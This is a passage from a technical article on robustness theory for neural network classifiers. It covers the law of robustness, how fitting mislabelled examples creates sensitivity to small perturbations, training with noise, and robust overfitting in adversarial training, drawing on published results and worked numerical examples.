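Doubling the stability halves this term, which supports the idea that stability limits the gap. But the result cannot show that a network which interpolates noisy data has a small gap. Such a network has no training errors and a true risk of at least R*, the lowest possible risk, so its gap is at least R*. The law uses the same inequality to show that if stability and size together would force the gap below R*, no classifier in the set can interpolate. It does not establish whether an interpolating network's risk is close to R*.

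### Why nd is not a required number of parameters

For MNIST, n × d is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. For CIFAR-10, it is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The theorems do not imply that a stable network needs n × d parameters.

One obstacle is the constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) derives a version of Bubeck and Sellke's law with explicit ones:

L ≥ (ε/512) × √(nd/(cQ)),

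where Q is p times a logarithm, plus a small term. The most favourable case is a perfect fit to coin-flip labels, for which ε = 1. With MNIST's values of n and d, and c = 1, this version rules out a Lipschitz constant below 1 only for models with fewer than about 180 parameters. It also requires nε² ≥ 4,096 × ln(16/δ). For 60,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, ε must then be at least 0.63, which is far more noise than MNIST's labels contain. These constants come from the method of proof and are probably far from the best possible, but nobody can infer a requirement of 47 million parameters from them.

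Another obstacle is the dimension of the data. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. They assume between 15 and 150 for MNIST, which gives 1 to 9 million when multiplied by the number of training images. They compare this with earlier experiments on adversarially trained networks, in which robust accuracy rose from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at around 3 million. So networks with far fewer than 47 million parameters were robust on MNIST.

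Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on new data, while the law is about training error, and they limited the change to each pixel rather than the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. It is also unclear what the noise level of MNIST should be.

Bubeck and Sellke apply the same reasoning to ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. Assuming that the true dimension is about a hundred times smaller, they estimate that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion in 2021, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet networks might not exist yet because nobody had trained one large enough. With the estimate of 40 dimensions, however, a robust network would need 560 million parameters, and networks of that size already existed.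 Bubeck and Sellke warn that such estimates of the dimension may be too low for their purpose, because isoperimetry makes a small, curved surface behave as if it had more dimensions. The predicted network size therefore varies by a factor of 20 or more depending on the dimension, which nobody has measured in the relevant sense.

Isoperimetry is also an assumption, and nobody has established it for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes it. More, Das and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Order Matter* that the lower bound on L for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region is of order n^(1/d). For MNIST's 60,000 images and 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and a thousand times as many images would raise it only to 1.023, so most of the law's strength in high dimension comes from isoperimetry.

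### What measurements show

Researchers had linked sensitivity to test error before they had these laws. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, 2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image collections and measured how much small changes in the input affected the outputs. Networks that responded less near the data tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Training on random labels made networks more sensitive, and training on extra, altered copies of the images made them less so. Jiang and colleagues (2019) compared more than forty measures that might predict performance on new data. According to von Berg and colleagues, the margin was one of the few that predicted it consistently, while many measures based on the size of the weights failed or even predicted the opposite.

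von Berg and colleagues tested whether class stability grows with size. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths (units per layer) of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. On CIFAR-10 they also trained convolutional networks with widths of up to 1,024. All networks in the results reached at least 99 percent training accuracy. One configuration, with eight layers of 128 units, failed to reach it on CIFAR-10 after 400 passes through the data, so they left it out.

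For the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, class stability rose with width and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar curve. But test accuracy was only about 50 percent, so even the most stable of these networks had a gap of nearly 50 percentage points between training and test accuracy. The eight-layer networks had between 1.2 and 36 million parameters, not counting biases, which is well below the 154 million that nd would suggest. The experiment therefore shows a trend with size but cannot test whether there is a threshold at nd.

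To measure stability, von Berg and colleagues ran several attacks on each test image, with Euclidean radii from 0.01 to 2.0, and recorded the smallest change that altered the answer. If no attack succeeded, they recorded 2.0. They call the averages conservative lower bounds because margins above 2.0 count only as 2.0, but the averages can also be too high, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin.

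Such estimates can still rank networks if the attacks work equally well on all of them. That is uncertain here, because the attacks failed mainly on the largest networks, which may have had larger margins or may just have been harder to attack. Von Berg and colleagues also divided the score gap by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which requires no attacks. This ratio also rose with width, so weak attacks alone are unlikely to explain the trend.

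Training time complicated the results on MNIST. With eight layers, stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks took up to seven passes through the data to reach 99 percent training accuracy, while the widest took only two. Training continues to enlarge the margins after the network classifies the training examples correctly, so the extra passes gave the narrow networks an advantage. When all networks trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

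In another test, von Berg and colleagues trained four-layer networks on artificial Gaussian data with a flat boundary between the classes. When the variance was small, stability rose with width and then levelled off. With a larger variance, which weakens the isoperimetry condition, stability rose and fell irregularly and was lower for the widest networks. Adding parameters therefore does not reliably make a network more stable, even among networks that all reach 99 percent training accuracy. von Berg and colleagues say that confirming this would take more widths and more complex data.

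A correlation between stability and test accuracy does not show that one causes the other, because greater width may improve both. A better test is to raise stability while keeping the network design fixed. Adversarial training does this, and in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark it made a network much more stable but less accurate on clean images. Adversarial training changes more than stability, so this test is also imperfect, but it does show that a more stable network does not always make fewer errors. Von Berg and colleagues themselves expect stability to stop rising as a network approaches the most accurate classifier, and beyond that point more stability must reduce accuracy.

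### Stability and robust accuracy on new data

The law of robustness relates training error to smoothness, but a developer usually wants to know how a model will perform on new inputs that have been perturbed. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the two are connected. More and colleagues address this question for models that return a number, using the robust loss, the largest squared error within distance ρ of an input.

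Their first result is simple to derive. Moving an input by ρ changes the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L by at most Lρ. If the ordinary training loss is T, the robust training loss is therefore at most (√T + Lρ)². On new data, the robust loss is at least the noise level σ², because no function can predict the noise. The gap between the two is then at least

σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

Suppose σ² = 0.25, ρ = 0.1, and the function fits every training label exactly. With L = 2, the robust training loss is at most 0.04, so the gap is at least 0.21. With L = 4, the gap is only guaranteed to be at least 0.09. The smoother function has the larger guaranteed gap because its smoothness keeps the robust training loss low but cannot reduce the noise in new labels. So when a model fits noisy labels, smoothness doesn't prevent a gap between robust performance on training data and on new data. The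 smoother function may still have the lower robust loss on new data, because the gap alone doesn't determine that loss.

More and colleagues then derive how steep a function must be to fit below the noise level. When they consider all bounded functions with Lipschitz constant L, the lower bound on L is still of order n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with a small robust loss on new data, the bound also depends on ρ. For a fixed ρ above zero, it no longer grows without limit as the training set grows, but approaches

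(σ − √(σ² − ε)) / ρ.

With σ = 0.5, ε = 0.16 and ρ = 0.1, this is 2. More and colleagues conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes at this local scale, but their formulas show only that the order of their lower bound changes. A function with a small robust loss also has a small ordinary loss, so their result for ρ = 0 applies to it, and that bound still grows like n^(1/d). The functions must therefore be just as steep as before, and the bound for ρ above zero is less tight.

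The result also requires far too many training examples to apply to images. The lower bound is positive only if ε is greater than 2C × n^(−1/d), where C is an unspecified constant that depends on the dimension. With C = 1, ε = 0.1 and 784 dimensions, this requires more than 10^1,020 training examples. With 10 dimensions, it still requires about 10 trillion. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and More and colleagues say it would do so only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. They report no experiments and leave the extension to classification losses for future work.

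## How fitting mislabelled examples creates sensitivity

When a classifier fits a mislabelled example, the region where it is wrong can be too small to affect test accuracy noticeably, yet a small change may be enough to move many correctly classified inputs into that region. Suppose the shopper's classifier fits her mistake at 0.75 by calling mangoes bad between 0.749 and 0.751. If all degrees of softness are equally common, it is wrong about one new mango in 500. But a change of 0.05 in softness can flip the answer for every mango between 0.70 and 0.80, which is a tenth of all mangoes. If the region shrank to the single point 0.75, the classifier would be right about practically every mango, but the same tenth would still be vulnerable.

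### Counting mislabelled neighbours

Suppose a small ball in the space of inputs holds 0.1 percent of the data, all with the same true label, and 1 percent of training labels are wrong at random. A training example then lies in the ball and has a wrong label with probability 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. With n independent examples, the probability that the ball contains at least one mislabelled example is

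1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

| Training examples | Expected mislabelled examples in the ball | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a classifier fits every label, it gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled example. When a ball contains such an example, a perturbation no longer than the ball's diameter can move any input in the ball to it, because no two points in a ball are farther apart than its diameter.

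More data of the same quality makes this worse. In a method that takes a vote among neighbouring examples, extra correct examples outvote a mistake, but a classifier that fits every label has to reproduce each mistake however many correct examples surround it. The necessary perturbation also shrinks. With a million examples, a ball holding only 0.005 percent of the data has the same 39 percent chance of containing a mislabelled example as the larger ball had with 50,000. If the data are spread evenly, the ball's radius is smaller by a factor of 1.35 in ten dimensions, but by only 0.1 percent in 3,072 dimensions.

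### Two theorems

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, extend the argument from one ball to many. Suppose K balls of radius ρ together hold at least a share c₁ of the data, each holds at least c₂/K, and no ball contains two classes. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If

n ≥ (K / (η c₂)) ln(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all n labels has a robust accuracy of at most 1 − c₁ for perturbations of up to 2ρ. With 1,000 balls that hold 0.1 percent each, 1 percent wrong labels and δ = 0.05, this takes about 990,000 examples. A perturbation of one diameter can then produce an error at every input.

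Real data may not form such convenient balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, drop the conditions that every ball holds enough data and contains only one class. They take any closed and bounded region C, with probability μ(C), and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. There are two classes, the true label depends only on the input, and random errors again affect each training label with probability η. If

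n ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust accuracy of at most 1 − μ(C)/4 for perturbations of up to ρ.

The proof loses a factor of two in each of two steps. It first keeps only the more common class in C, which has at least half of C's probability. It then discards every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of that class. It discards at most N balls, so together they hold at most half of the class. Each remaining ball has enough probability that it almost certainly contains a mislabelled example. If η and δ are as before and 1,000 balls cover all the data, 8.5 million examples ensure that robust accuracy is at most 75 percent.

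Both theorems hold for any type of classifier and any training method, provided that the classifier fits the training labels exactly, the label errors are random, and there are enough examples that mislabelled ones lie close to other inputs.

### Experiments with wrong labels

In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (2021), the published version of the 2020 paper, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues made a simple dataset from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. Each example was one of these images with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. They flipped some of the labels in a training set of 4,000 examples, trained a four-layer network, and attacked it with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel.

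The result depended on the variance of the noise. With a variance of 0.1, the copies were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. With a variance of 0.5, it fitted every label, and accuracy under attack fell by more than clean accuracy. With a variance of 0.3, accuracy under attack fell rapidly once the network began to fit wrong labels, while clean accuracy stayed close to 100 percent.

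They found a similar pattern on the full MNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10 with three network designs. As they randomised more training labels, accuracy under attack fell sharply and clean accuracy much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal give approximate figures from the plot for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, a DenseNet-121. With 10 percent label noise, changes of 0.004 per value reduced its accuracy to 20 percent. With 70 percent noise, changes of 0.001 were enough. Both changes are far below the usual attack size of 0.031.

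### Why networks are more fragile than the theorems predict

For images, the theorems require impossible amounts of data. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that applying their theorem to MNIST with changes of 0.2 per pixel would take more than 10^784 examples. This overstates the number of balls needed to cover the input space. Five intervals of width 0.2 cover each pixel's range, so 5^784 cubes, or about 10^548, are enough. Both numbers are far larger than the 50,000 training images with which the effect appeared.

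A better proof could not remove this requirement without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider points drawn uniformly at random from a sphere in d dimensions and a classifier that is right everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. Even when it fits 1.01^d examples, at any noise rate, its robust accuracy for Euclidean changes below 0.25 approaches 100 percent as d grows, because random points on such a sphere are so far apart that hardly any input has a mislabelled neighbour. For d = 3,072, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion examples.

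Even the experiment with two digits does not match the counting argument. With a variance of 0.3, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than 64/255 in most of their 784 pixels, so the attack could not have moved a test image onto a mislabelled training image. Sanyal and colleagues found that most attacked images lay close to mislabelled examples of the other class, but they measured distance using the values the network computes just before its last layer. In pixels, the network's errors must have extended far beyond the mislabelled examples that caused them.

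Paleka and Sanyal reach the same conclusion from the CIFAR-10 figures. Raising the label noise from 10 to 70 percent, a sevenfold increase in wrong labels, cut the necessary perturbation to a quarter of its size. If the harm came only from small balls around mislabelled examples, and the data varied in k dimensions, the perturbation would shrink by a factor of 7^(1/k). A factor of four requires k = 1.4, which is far too low for photographs. With 40 dimensions, the perturbation would shrink by only about 5 percent.

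One proposed explanation is that networks extend wrong labels in directions in which the data hardly vary. In one experiment, a small network was trained on 50 points with three coordinates. The first coordinate decided the true label, the third was nearly constant, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The network fitted all 50 labels. It gave almost every point one label where the third coordinate was 0.04, and the other label where it was −0.04. For points on the plane midway between, changing the third coordinate by at most about 0.04 could therefore flip nearly any answer, even though only a small part of that plane lay within 0.04 of a mislabelled point.

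For single-hidden-layer networks, Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that the number of examples needed to guarantee this harm grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of units. The conjecture is unproven, so the evidence that wrong labels make image classifiers fragile still comes from experiments. The counting argument proves the harm only for data with close neighbours.

### Linear classifiers that fit wrong labels and stay robust

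Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that fitting wrong labels can be harmless even under attack. In their model, an input is x = yμ + ξ, where the true label y is 1 or −1, μ is a fixed vector and ξ is random noise that is independent across coordinates. Some training labels are wrong. They train a linear classifier adversarially by gradient descent, starting from zero.

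A small example shows how this can work. It has 50 training inputs of 10,000 numbers each, with standard Gaussian noise, a vector μ of length 10 and five wrong labels. The classifier's weights are the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its training label. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the classifier that Chen and colleagues' method produces after one step.

A mislabelled example's score has two main parts. Its product with itself adds about 10,100 towards the wrong label, and its products with the other 49 examples add about 4,100 towards the true one. The first part is larger, so the classifier fits the wrong label. A new input's score doesn't include a product with itself. It averages about 4,000 towards the true label, with a standard deviation of about 810, so the classifier gets fewer than one new input in a million wrong. The weight vector also has a length of about 810, so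 a typical new input is about 4.9 from the boundary. An attack of length 1 raises the error rate only to about 4 in 100,000.

The classifier can do this because it fits each mistake along a direction specific to that example, and new inputs are nearly perpendicular to that direction. Chen and colleagues ensure this by requiring

d ≥ C × max{ n‖μ‖², n² ln(n/δ) },

where C is an unspecified constant. The attack must also be smaller than the margin between the two labels in the training data, and the share of wrong labels must be below a fixed limit. If the length of μ grows like d^r, with r above 1/4 and at most 1/2, robust accuracy against Euclidean changes approaches the best possible value as d grows. In experiments with 50 training examples and 10 percent wrong labels, the classifier fitted every label. Its robust accuracy rose steadily towards 90 percent, the maximum when a tenth of the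 test labels are wrong too, for r = 0.3 and r = 0.4. For r = 0.2, it eventually declined.

The condition on the dimension explains the difference. In the example with 10,000 numbers, any two inputs are about 140 apart, so no small ball contains both a mislabelled example and another input. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the condition. With C = 1 and ignoring δ, each of its 50,000 training images would need about 27 billion numbers. Its images have 3,072 numbers, which would allow a training set of only about 30.

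Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, study a similar model without attacks, in which the dimension is only a fixed multiple of the number of examples. In that model, if a linear classifier fits wrong labels, its error rate on new data does not fall to zero as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues report trends similar to their linear results for small two-layer networks on artificial data, but they prove no theorem for networks. They also acknowledge that overfitting during adversarial training has reduced robustness on real images.

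### Human mistakes and random mistakes

Random labelling errors affect typical and unusual examples at the same rate, whereas people mostly mislabel unusual ones. Random errors are therefore more likely to fall in dense regions, where each one endangers many inputs. Suppose half of the data form 10 large clusters and the other half form 10,000 tiny ones, with each cluster narrower than the allowed perturbation and far from the others. If a training set of 10,000 examples has 100 wrong labels spread at random, about 50 of them fall in the large clusters. Nearly every large cluster then contains a wrong label, so about half of all inputs are vulnerable. If all 100 wrong labels fall in tiny clusters, they endanger at most 100 of those clusters, which contain 0.5 percent of the inputs. Paleka and Sanyal prove a general version of this contrast.

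A further test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human labels. Three annotators labelled each image, and the majority vote was wrong for about 9 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and 40 percent of the CIFAR-100 images. Networks that fitted these labels withstood attacks better than networks that fitted the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The mislabelled images also had high memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when training leaves it out. These scores support the idea that the mislabelled images were unusual.

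Paleka and Sanyal also prove that random errors do at least half as much damage as the worst deliberate choice of mislabelled examples, given twice the perturbation size and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor. If a poisoner makes half of all inputs vulnerable by mislabelling 1 percent of 50,000 examples, the theorem requires 1.8 million examples with random errors to guarantee half that damage with 95 percent probability. That training set is 37 times as large and contains 37 times as many wrong labels.

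### Networks that do not fit every label

Exact fitting is common on small datasets but not on large ones. Wen and colleagues note that leading networks often leave some training examples unfitted. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 500 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, its loss on new images got worse as it fitted the training set more closely. A ResNet-18 fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly without such harm, but when they added wrong labels, its accuracy on new images rose at first and later fell steeply. Ordinary tests can therefore sometimes reveal overfitting to label noise.

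The counting argument still applies to a network that fits only some of the wrong labels, but the probability of finding a fitted mistake in the ball is lower. With a million examples, if the network fits a random tenth of the wrong labels, the chance that the ball with 0.1 percent of the data contains a fitted mistake falls from above 99.99 percent to 63 percent.

Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted, but it may still fit most of them. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15 percent of the MNIST training images random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. If they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would have been wrong, since a tenth would be right by chance. The adversarially trained network would then have fitted roughly 7,100 wrong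 labels, or nearly nine in ten.

### Cleaning labels and stopping early

Correcting labels reduces the number of mislabelled neighbours, but the error rate has to keep falling as the dataset grows to stop the chance of having one from rising. For the ball with 0.1 percent of the data, halving the error rate to 0.5 percent lowers the chance of a mislabelled example from 39 to 22 percent when the dataset has 50,000 examples. When it has a million, the chance at the halved error rate is still 99.3 percent, and lowering it to 39 percent requires an error rate of 0.05 percent.

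The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes how developers can correct suspicious labels, leave those examples out, or use a loss that gives them less influence. Many methods use training loss to find suspicious labels. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), networks tend to learn patterns from correctly labelled examples first and fit wrong labels later, so an example whose loss stays small probably has a correct label.

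Networks do not always fit correct labels first, however. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic with heavy label noise, and the networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. A filter that kept the examples with the smallest losses would therefore keep mislabelled ones. The networks still learned the arithmetic, and even with 80 percent label noise, Liu and Lu could extract its structure from the trained network and reach nearly perfect test accuracy.

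Clean labels alone do not make a network robust. Human labels on CIFAR-10 nearly match the original ones, which suggests that correcting human mistakes there would help little. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the remaining fragility to the features networks learn. When they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its scores into broader classes, it withstood attacks better than a network trained directly on the broader classes.

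Stopping training early can prevent a network from fitting wrong labels. In the experiment with two digits, the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones after 20 steps. Far fewer attacks succeeded at that point than after 160 steps, when it had fitted every example. Wen and colleagues prove for their linear model that stopping at a suitable time brings the error rate on new data close to zero, whereas fitting every label does not. One possible reason, cited in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks (2025)*, is that large networks can fit wrong labels only if their weights move far from their starting values.

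Leaving examples unfitted also has a cost, because some of them are correct but rare. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on images with increasingly strong adversarial perturbations, measured in Euclidean length:

| Clean accuracy | No perturbation in training | Perturbations of 0.25 | Perturbations of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On training images | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| On test images | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

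Adversarially trained networks got unusual CIFAR-10 training images wrong more often than typical ones, and they also tended to fail on test images that resembled the unusual ones. Training that skips hard-to-fit examples cannot distinguish a cat mislabelled as a dog from a correctly labelled dog of a rare breed. A person who rechecks the labels usually can, so manual cleaning can remove mislabelled images and keep rare but correctly labelled ones.

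## Overfitting when a classifier is trained on perturbed inputs

Developers perturb training inputs to make a classifier more stable, but this also changes how much it overfits. Random noise usually stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Adversarial training can increase overfitting. After a certain point, further training makes the network better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

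### Random noise as a penalty on slope

A regularizer changes training to favour simpler functions over a closer fit to the training data. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that training with small random noise on the inputs acts as a regularizer that penalises steep functions.

Take an input x with target t and a network with one output y(x), which training fits by the squared error ½(y − t)². Each time the example comes up, the developer adds fresh noise ξ to the input. The noise has mean zero and variance η² in each number, independently between numbers. For small noise,

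y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ·∇y(x) + ½ ξᵀHξ,

where ∇y is the list of slopes of y in each input number and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise removes the terms in which ξ appears once, because ξ is as often positive as negative. What remains, up to order η², is

½(y − t)² + ½η²‖∇y‖² + ½η²(y − t) × (sum of the second derivatives).

(The article prints half of this coefficient for the last term, which doesn't change the result.) At each input, the function that minimises the total differs from the average target by an amount of order η². Averaged over the targets, y − t is therefore of order η², so the last term is of order η⁴ and can be neglected. Training with noise then amounts to training without noise on the squared error plus ½η²‖∇y‖².

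With η = 0.1, a slope of 1 adds 0.005 to the error, while a slope of 10 adds 0.5, as much as predicting 0 when the target is 1.

The derivation assumes small noise, a large training set and a network flexible enough to come close to the average target. Even then, noise training limits only the average squared slope at the data. A certificate needs a bound on the slope everywhere around an input, which noise training alone doesn't provide.

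For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, Bishop finds a similar penalty divided by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability. If y is the standard logistic function of a score a, the penalty equals ½η² y(1 − y)‖∇a‖². The penalty on the score's slope therefore weakens as the network becomes confident, and is about 25 times weaker at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5.

Larger noise can keep the classifier from reproducing the shopper's mistake. If she trains on endless noisy copies of her ten mangoes, with good as 1 and bad as 0, the best prediction at any softness is an average of the ten labels, each weighted by how likely the noise is to move that mango to that softness. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, the prediction at 0.75 is 0.21, so the classifier still reproduces her mistake. With a standard deviation of 0.1, which is the spacing between her mangoes, the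 prediction is 0.59 because the correctly labelled neighbours outweigh the mistake. The classifier is then right about every mango except a few just above 0.5.

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe this as blurring the target function with the noise distribution. They add that training needs many more passes over the examples, because the noise has to average out. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop found close similarities between the effects of early stopping and training with noise, and recommended an explicit penalty for most practical applications.

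Too much noise makes a network underfit, so it misses real patterns in the training data along with the mistakes. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, trained a network to rank images by similarity. Its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with noise of 0.1 per pixel and 5,065 with noise of 0.2. They therefore trained the network on the task with clean images only, and added a separate loss that penalised it when its output for a noisy copy differed from its output for the original.

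### Networks trained on heavily corrupted inputs

In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of the training images, with probability p, by a random value. They kept the labels correct and tested on clean images. At p = 0.75, people can hardly recognise the images, but small fully connected networks trained on them classified about 80 to 90 percent of clean MNIST digits correctly, and 70 to 80 percent of clean images in Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

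Their explanation is that such a network compares a new image with the average image of each class. If x_k is pixel k of the new image, it chooses the class i with the largest value of

(1/d) Σ_k x_k × (average of pixel k in class i − average of pixel k in all classes).

A single corrupted image contains almost no usable information, but the noise largely cancels out over thousands of images, leaving the class average. Tahmassebpur and colleagues show that, for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to (1 − p)² × d × (training images per class) as p, the share of corrupted pixels, approaches 1. If the share of surviving pixels falls from 10 to 5 percent, keeping the same ratio therefore takes four times as many images. Wide but finite networks matched this rule closely at high corruption and began to depart from it below about p =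 0.9.

This is another case of benign interpolation. The theory's infinitely wide network fits every corrupted training image exactly, but the noise it fits only adds random variation to its scores for new images. The noise is drawn once for each image, whereas in Bishop's derivation it is drawn again each time the image is used.

Accuracy on clean images fell as p rose, and accuracy on corrupted images was highest when the training images were corrupted by about the same amount, so a developer can't conclude that more corruption is better. The three datasets also contain simple, centred images. Class averages are probably much poorer templates for photographs, in which objects appear in many positions and colours.

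### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training replaces random perturbations with harmful ones. If θ stands for the network's weights and Δ for the set of allowed perturbations, its aim is

minimise over θ: Σ_i max over δ in Δ of loss( f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i ).

The inner maximum is the greatest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause at training example i, and the outer minimum is over the weights. Neither has an exact solution for large networks, so developers approximate both. With changes of up to ε per pixel, the usual procedure for each batch of images is:

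1. Start from a small random perturbation.
2. Work out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by a fixed step in that direction.
3. Cut back any total change larger than ε, and repeat from step 2, often about ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

For example, with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the next step for a pixel already raised by 7/255 would bring the total increase to 9/255, so the procedure reduces the increase to 8/255.

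A calculation like Bishop's shows how much stronger this is than random noise. Suppose y is nearly linear around x and an attack may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The greatest squared error is then ½(|y − t| + ε‖∇y‖)², or

½(y − t)² + ε|y − t| × ‖∇y‖ + ½ε²‖∇y‖².

The last term equals the noise penalty with η = ε. But noise of that strength in each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about 55ε. Noise with a total length of ε would give a penalty 3,072 times smaller. The middle term has no counterpart in noise training, because random changes increase and decrease the error equally often.

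However, these slopes are measured at the training examples, so a network can lower its adversarial training loss by becoming flat around those examples but not around new ones.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained networks on four image collections. Throughout training, they measured robust error, the share of images that a network misclassifies under attack.

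Training on CIFAR-10 ran for about 200 passes through the data, and the size of the weight updates dropped after 100 and 150 passes. Shortly after the first drop, robust error on test images fell to 43.2 percent. It then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets, with both usual measures of perturbation size.

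| Images | Attack size | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 per value | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | Euclidean length 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
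| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Changing the update size more gradually smoothed the curves but didn't remove the overfitting, and the lowest error was higher. Changing the size of the network didn't remove it either. Larger networks showed double descent, as in ordinary training, so double descent doesn't explain why robust error rises during a single run.

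The finding also changed how researchers compared training methods. Much of the apparent advantage of the TRADES variant, for example, had come from stopping training early. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4 percent, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues matched that figure with standard adversarial training by keeping the network from the best point in the run. When they trained with TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6 percent.

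The best stopping point was chosen using the test images, so the lowest errors are slightly too low. With 10,000 test images, chance variation in a single measurement is about half a percentage point, which can't account for a rise of 8.2 points. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate should choose the stopping point on a separate set of images.

### Why robust error rises again

One proposed cause is a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of Gaussian inputs, each made up of d numbers. The class averages are θ* and −θ*, where θ* has length √d, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One training example is enough for 99 percent ordinary accuracy. If each number can be changed by up to ε, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for 99 percent robust accuracy.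 With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm can achieve robust accuracy much better than guessing.

The square root comes from errors in the learned weights. Suppose d = 3,072, every number in θ* is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. The classifier's weights are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The errors in individual weights mostly cancel in the score of an ordinary input, but an attacker can choose the sign of every change so that the effects of these errors add up. With ε = 0.5, a classifier trained on one example has about 2 percent robust accuracy, although its ordinary accuracy is above 99.9 percent. With 4 examples, robust accuracy is about 74 percent, and with 16 it is above 99.9 percent.

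Experiments partly fit this account. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified all attacked training images but only 47 percent of attacked test images. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small. They attribute this to MNIST's nearly black-or-white pixels, because in a second data model with such inputs, a classifier that first rounds each number to one of two values needs no extra examples to be robust.

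A shortage of data explains why robust error is higher on test images than on training images, but it doesn't by itself explain why robust test error rises during training, since the number of examples stays the same.

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, split the gap into two parts. Draw two training sets independently from the same source, and adversarially train network 1 on set 1 and network 2 on set 2. Write ℓ(i; j, k) for the loss of network i on set j when an attacker has chosen the perturbations to harm network k. Set 2 is new data for network 1, so the average gap for adversarial training is

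E[ ℓ(1; 2, 1) − ℓ(1; 1, 1) ].

Adding and subtracting ℓ(1; 2, 2) gives

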